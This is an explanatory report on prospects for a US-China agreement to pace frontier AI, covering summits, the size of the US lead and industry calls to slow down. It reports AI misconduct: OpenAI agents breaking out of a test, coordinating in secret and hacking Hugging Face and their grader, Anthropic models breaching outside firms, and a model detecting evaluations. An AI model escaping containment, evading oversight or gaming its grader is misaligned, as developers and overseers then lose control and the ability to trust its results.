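# Whether the United States and China would agree to pace frontier AI, and how far this can be predicted

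## What would an agreement to pace AI be, and who would have to join it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. In a pacing agreement, governments would commit to limiting how fast frontier AI advances while allowing development to continue. The United States and China have no such agreement.

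Building these systems takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Companies use chips both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, so how a company divides them affects how fast its research goes. Compute is also physical, which gives governments something they can regulate. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, describes two ways to regulate it, which are controlling the movement of the hardware and redesigning it to enforce rules itself.

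Much of the argument about speed concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Because each improvement would help produce the next, progress could speed up sharply, perhaps leading to superintelligence, which here means AI better than the best humans at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for a joint US-Chinese slowdown. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview. His interviewer pointed out that some serious researchers expect superhuman AI much later.

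Kokotajlo gives five reasons for slowing down. He worries most about loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company. He also thinks one to three companies could take over most of the economy's work with AI whose values they had chosen in private. He sees a danger of war because the balance of power could shift sharply towards whichever country built superintelligence first. His other two reasons are mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or criminals. He told Axios' *First look* that more time would help with all five, because society could prepare and researchers could work on the unsolved problems.

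Delay also has drawbacks. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, supports a slowdown but concedes that attempts to hold back technology have a terrible record and have often led to avoidable poverty and death. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks superintelligence is close and very dangerous, so someone who expects slow, ordinary progress has little reason to agree.

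### Dialogue, guardrail, pacing agreement and halt

Much of the contact between Washington and Beijing over AI would not change how fast AI is developed, though news reports often treat any such contact as movement towards a slowdown.

A dialogue commits officials to talk but doesn't require any company to change what it does. For example, the two governments might agree to meet twice a year and keep a hotline open for AI incidents, which is roughly as far as the 2026 summits went.

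A safety guardrail is a rule about how developers build, test or release AI. For instance, two governments could agree that no company may widely release a powerful model until evaluators judge its risks to international security manageable. Such a rule might delay a release, but a company whose models pass the tests quickly can keep developing as fast as it likes.

A pacing agreement limits how fast AI advances. 80,000 Hours gives an example from Kokotajlo's list of early policies, under which companies would have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and could spend only 20% on research and development. Two governments could write the same rule into a treaty. It would spare the companies' revenue and reduce the number of experiments they can run. But research could still grow as companies added chips, because the rule limits only the share of compute spent on it. A serious agreement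 would probably also need to limit either total compute or what the models can do. Alexander describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate.

A halt stops all frontier development, for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a halt in which the whole world suspends new training runs while negotiators work out rules for resuming. Existing models could keep serving customers in the meantime. A halt and a pacing agreement can therefore be stages of one deal, as they are in *AI 2040*.

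Some proposals are close to pacing agreements. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh suggests that the two countries begin by opening their AI progress to each other and checking each other's large data centres. Marsh presents this as groundwork and says it would not in itself limit the United States strategically. It is therefore not a pacing agreement, though it would make one easier to reach later.

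### Who would have to take part

The United States and China are the first countries that would have to join, because they lead the field. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025. A slowdown that left out either country would leave a leading developer free to carry on.

The countries that control the supply of chips come next. Alexander names Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China as the main designers of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as the main manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. If a government that controlled one of these steps stayed outside the agreement, it could help a third country build up compute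 beyond the agreed limits.

How much these smaller players matter is debatable. The agreement that Kokotajlo outlined to 80,000 Hours would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. Alexander regards the wider membership as a courtesy, because no other country can do much with AI alone, and he thinks new chips would be easy to control because all the relevant firms are in the United States, China or states that depend on them. He seems to underestimate the difficulty with Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as its own territory, so an agreement that sent Chinese inspectors into TSMC's factories would raise the political dispute over sovereignty in addition to the technical problems of tracking chips.

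The United States could slow down before all these parties sign. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more worried about being overtaken. He argues that without China's participation, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, quotes this argument and disputes it.

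### How far ahead is the United States?

Most careful estimates for 2026 put the gap at six to eight months, but some observers put it at a couple of weeks. These estimates often measure different things.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. CAISI estimates the abilities from results in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fits a trend line through each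 country's best publicly released models and compares the two lines.

How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen, and there the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

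Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds an average gap of seven months between US and Chinese models since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is weak evidence of the gap in the second half of 2026, because the newest models it includes date from December 2025.

In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The figure of a couple of weeks comes from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The same article reports a ranking in which K3 trailed only the two latest American models. This is a snapshot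 from the release of one strong model. CAISI's own assessment of K3 was preliminary, and for cybersecurity it relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The gap then seems to have widened again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article warned that the gap could reach nine months because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation.

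Even with perfect tests, someone has to decide how to measure the gap between Chinese and American models. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores between an American model from January and a better one from April. Counting from the January model gives a gap of six months, which is too long, while counting from the April model gives three, which is too short. CAISI uses trend lines, which avoid both errors but smooth over sudden changes like the arrival of K3.

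In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Neither figure can be converted into months, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and a small difference can represent a long stretch of work. On another index, Tom's Hardware noted, the leading American model was ahead by 65 points to 47 in November. Epoch AI's four-month gap is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, so it doesn't measure the gap between countries, although many Chinese models are open-weight.

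For publicly released models, the best-supported estimate of the gap is six to eight months, with a real chance that it is sometimes much smaller for short periods. These comparisons exclude models that companies keep for internal use. A month of lead could matter much more if AI takes over AI research. In the default projection of *AI 2040*, which hardlyworking1 quotes, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and nobody had a clear answer.

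### Plan A and the alternatives

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not offer the story as a prediction and gives it fairly low odds. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, which includes obstructing the United States when that serves them. The story can therefore help a reader judge whether China might accept such a deal, but not whether an American president would propose it.

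In the story, a president who takes office after the 2028 election has five options.

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and AI continues to advance under shared limits.
- Plan B: the United States slows its own development somewhat while holding China back by force or pressure, including sabotage of Chinese AI projects.
- Plan C: the United States slows down a little, by no more than its lead over China allows.
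- Plan D: American companies race ahead as fast as they can, and the government does little to restrain them.
- Plan S: governments shut frontier development down.

Plan A and Plan S are more alike than their names make them sound, because the versions of Plan S that the group finds most sensible also end with development resuming. The group prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any treaty to break down eventually and wants the world to have made progress on safety before then.

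Plans B, C and D can all follow an attempt at Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the group's short sketches of these plans, Washington negotiates but refuses to let China verify American compliance, and the talks fail. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the most common criticisms of the proposal. The first two are that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either.

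Those criticisms can rest on different grounds. A government may refuse a deal because it sees no need to restrain AI. It may also badly want control and still refuse to negotiate. Marsh defines Plan B this way, as a scenario in which the US government has committed itself to managing AI but has no strong international agreement. A poll in which most Americans favour strict rules for AI companies would be evidence that they want control, but very weak evidence about whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. For both Washington and Beijing, there are therefore two separate questions: whether the government wants to control AI and, if it does, whether it would negotiate with its rival.

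## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury Secretary, their leaders reached a broader understanding on military AI in November 2026, but neither government has published it. None of these commitments limits how fast either country can develop AI.

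Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the short accounts that governments publish after a meeting. The United States and China usually write theirs separately, so one sometimes reports a commitment that the other leaves out. A commitment that appears in both is much better evidence of agreement than one that an official describes on television the next day.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology sector. Neither government promised to change anything, and they held no second round before President Biden left office.

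Biden and President Xi Jinping went further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during the yearly summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting. They didn't define human control or provide a way to check it. For example, an AI system could still interpret warnings of an attack and recommend a launch to a human commander. The statement also covers only military uses of AI, so either country could train a far more capable model without breaking it.

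### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft orders, farm purchases, supplies of rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. But on 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

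The two governments probably differed over what to publicise, not over what their leaders had agreed. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. The White House confirmed the dialogue in September.

Guo's announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover. Over the summer, Asia Times (2026) reported that frontier model risks and intellectual property protection would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington.

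### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments wrote about AI. One item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-US AI Dialogue, in which officials would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The next round of the dialogue was due in November. The White House published almost the same text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", or SI.

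SI is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general, so the "SI Dialogue" is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept "AI" in its own list. The name matters little in practice, but the episode is a reason for caution when only Washington reports that Xi has agreed to something.

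The incident channel was the main new commitment on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would tell the other. It is hard to know, for example, whether Washington would have to report an incident like the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, in which both companies were American.

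Those details were still missing in mid-November. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might hesitate to use it anyway, because a warning about its own model could reveal the model's abilities and weaknesses to a rival.

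China's list of outcomes contains nothing about AI chips, intellectual property or limits on development. It records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but this is not specific to AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). This is a fair description of the dialogue, which China had already announced in May, but it gives too little credit to the incident channel.

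Bessent suggested that later talks could go further. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the two topics he had in mind were how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But a protocol for responding to such agents would apply after one was already out of control, and it wouldn't require anyone to develop AI more slowly beforehand.

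### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could improve testing in both countries, but it would become a safety guardrail only if the governments required companies to pass the tests, because companies could otherwise ignore the other country's methods.

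On 16 November, six days after the speech and three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, describes the change. Chip restrictions can slow Chinese AI, but they are not a pacing agreement, because China hasn't consented to them and they leave American developers free to continue. They resemble the pressure on China in the AI Futures Project's Plan B, but without that plan's American slowdown.

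Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public despite the chip dispute. In his opening remarks Trump spoke about Iran, energy shipments and trade, while Xi spoke about managing differences.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese readout is more general and doesn't mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, summarises it as a call for the two countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

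Bessent also described the scope of the understanding in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then speaking only of major military operations. Armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and analyse intelligence, so a rule about every decision could affect a lot of routine work. Under a rule about major operations, a general might approve a campaign and leave the individual strikes to software. Bessent's remarks don't make clear whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, a question raised by Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

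Trump and Xi probably discussed something of this kind. Xi had already accepted a narrower rule for nuclear weapons, and the Chinese line about human control is compatible with what Bessent said. Still, until Beijing confirms the military part, the claim rests on an American report of an oral understanding. Both armies also have reasons to want a loose interpretation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. Requiring a human to approve each step would slow those decisions somewhat.

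It isn't clear what became of the November exchange the governments had promised in Washington. The Korea Times thought the White House probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also had to cover trade and Iran. Reuters' report of Bessent's comments after the trip includes no result on testing practices.

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a declaration. Rim Country Gazette's *Trump Got Played by Putin and Xi* (2026), a blog post hostile to Trump, lists UN reform, energy markets, the International Criminal Court and avoiding nuclear war in its summary of the declaration, but not AI.

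### Where each government stands on slowing down

Trump has opposed slowing AI throughout the autumn, though his remarks about safety rules have varied. The Straits Times reported that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mills quotes him as wanting to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. He also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a November interview he sounded more open to safety rules, saying, "I don't mind guardrails."

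Trump then gave a speech to the APEC leaders on 19 November, which The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes at length. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements, which needed careful management. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

These remarks are consistent if Trump would accept some safety rules, provided that Americans write them and they don't slow American companies. That would allow testing requirements at home and more talks with Beijing, but not a pacing agreement. His views on guardrails seem to have softened between September and November, so they may change again. His remarks about speed have not shifted in the same way.

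Bessent emphasizes cooperation more than Trump does. In New York he said that new kinds of risk management would become necessary as AI advanced, although he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. After Shenzhen he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible for a rule about who can order an attack, since a country can follow it and still try to build the best models. Competition would be much more likely to affect a pacing agreement, which would restrict the development of those models.

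China's public statements are friendlier to international rules but contain little about the speed of AI development. In September, Xi told Trump that AI should remain "always under human control" and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He added that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*), which sounds like a complaint about American chip restrictions. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. China could hold all these positions while developing AI as fast as it can.

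By late September, some American AI executives had publicly called for slower AI development. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo about the new dialogue. He called it an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said that the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. In the Express Tribune's account of his answer, he did not say whether development should slow down.

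Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to a principle that could support pacing. Both governments had endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang said that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". If both countries stopped seeking such an advantage in AI, they would have less reason to race. But Wang was describing the whole relationship and did not apply the principle to AI. His statement is also only China's interpretation of the agreed phrase, and is hard to reconcile with Trump's insistence on American leadership.

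The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Beijing wants a central role for the UN, while Trump rejects "globalist regulation". A bilateral agreement might avoid this dispute if each government regulated its own companies, as Kokotajlo proposes. Officials could at least discuss such an agreement in the new dialogue.

Trump's statements are evidence against both conditions for an agreement, because he doesn't want to slow AI down and opposes international rules that would do so. The Chinese statements are good evidence that Beijing is willing to talk, but very weak evidence about whether it wants AI to advance more slowly.

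### What kind of commitments are these?

Most of the commitments are forms of dialogue. The two rules about military decisions come closest to guardrails, but they apply to armed forces, not AI developers.

| Meeting | Commitment | Who reported it | Type | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None beyond the talks themselves | Both governments, separately | Dialogue | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | Guardrail on military use | No |
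| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold government talks on AI | China at first, then both | Dialogue | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Set up a regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Dialogue | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Open a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Dialogue | No |
| Before Shenzhen, November 2026 | Exchange testing practices (expected) | Bessent, in a speech | Dialogue | No |
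| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Guardrail on military use, unconfirmed by China | No |

The commitments have become somewhat more specific since Geneva. The governments have gone from a single round of talks to a standing dialogue and a planned alert system, and Bessent now mentions loss of control as a possible topic. Any pacing agreement would need channels like these. But governments that intend to keep racing also have good reasons to want an alert system, so the plan for one is weak evidence that the two countries are moving towards a slowdown.

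As of late November 2026, the next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Reuters expects their meeting to decide the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Its report doesn't mention AI among the matters left for Miami.

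## Who came to support slowing AI in 2026, and why?

In 2026, opinion changed most inside the AI companies. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Public opinion changed much less, because most American voters already wanted slower development in 2023. Some members of Congress now want to halt frontier development until the government has written new safety rules. The White House has accepted voluntary safety commitments but still opposes a slowdown.

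### Why companies stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A revision that took effect on 24 February removed the company's pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

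OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. She explains that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win over its customers, investors and researchers. Every company might therefore prefer a general slowdown but still refuse to go first.

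On this reasoning, a company can drop a promise to stop alone and still sincerely support a rule that slows everyone. But it can also use the lack of such a rule as an excuse to carry on. Outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing until a government proposes a rule and companies have to respond.

### The July break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according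 to Anadolu Agency.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage. It mattered politically because it was real, and people who warned about loss of control had mostly relied on hypothetical cases. Some coverage was confused. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, for example, described the agent as part of a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which made a break-in sound like an experiment gone wrong.

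OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August and strengthened its defences, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report. It then released its new model, Astra. Rodriguez says that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI accepted a costly delay because of the incident, but it still decided by itself when to end it.

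In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called recent misbehaviour by AI models a "warning shot". They wanted AI companies to coordinate on pacing until safety research caught up, a step that no single state could require.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei. A day later there were 1,224. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and lists other prominent signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

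The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be there in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

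As a group, the employees therefore supported only having the option of an international agreement. People with different views could sign because the wording was cautious. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that coordination might be needed and would take preparation. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, saying that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was deliberately vague and thought this was right, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

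Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The next day, Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore had support from management as well as staff.

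Support was also uneven. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees that each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor measure of opinion, since many employees may never have seen the letter and others may have agreed with it but not signed. Still, the signatories were a small minority of staff, though unusually senior.

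Some employees went further in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes more resignations, a day of testimony in New York City and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees. He calls this a preference cascade, in which seeing others speak up leads people to voice opinions they had kept to themselves. If he is right, part of the change in 2026 was that people became willing to state beliefs they already held.

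### What the companies' leaders asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Unlike the employees in July, he wanted companies to start slowing down immediately. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

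Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't limit speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

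The other executives agreed with different parts of this.

- Altman supported pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. He told ynet's readers, in a series of posts the site translated, that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that companies could begin without waiting for a law. He wanted uniform federal safety rules and said international coordination would need Washington's help.
- Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases without pacing development.
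- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model as an example of how companies could act individually.

In late November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, sounded more worried than Zuckerberg had. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* summarises an essay in which he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and said it was hard to imagine humans controlling unconstrained self-improvement. He wanted the industry to leave its default path, but he didn't say whether Meta was on it, and the summary includes no proposal for a law or treaty. His essay is better evidence of concern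 at Meta than of support for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants federal legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully automated AI research. He also supports talks with China on AI safety, alongside the chip controls. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

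The delay partly reverses the February decision, because Anthropic is again holding back without a promise from anyone else. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI also published its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) over time and suggested that this could help with pacing.

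By December, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI favoured binding domestic rules and some form of coordination with other countries. Neither had said on what terms they would accept a pacing agreement with China.

### The White House chose self-regulation

President Trump rejected the executives' appeal within days. On 14 September he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX" and said the government already had enough authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, but includes measures against national security risks.

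On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

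The four commitments are safety guardrails, so a company could meet them all and still double its research budget. The text does say that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The White House had moved a little towards domestic safety standards, but it still did not support binding rules or the option of a pacing agreement.

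### Congress and the midterms

In Congress, the members who wanted new rules differed over how far to go. In late July, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would turn the main requirements of California's and New York's AI safety laws into federal law, including reports on incidents and catastrophic risks, and create an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently override the states' rules. He worries that if the federal official in charge chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could.

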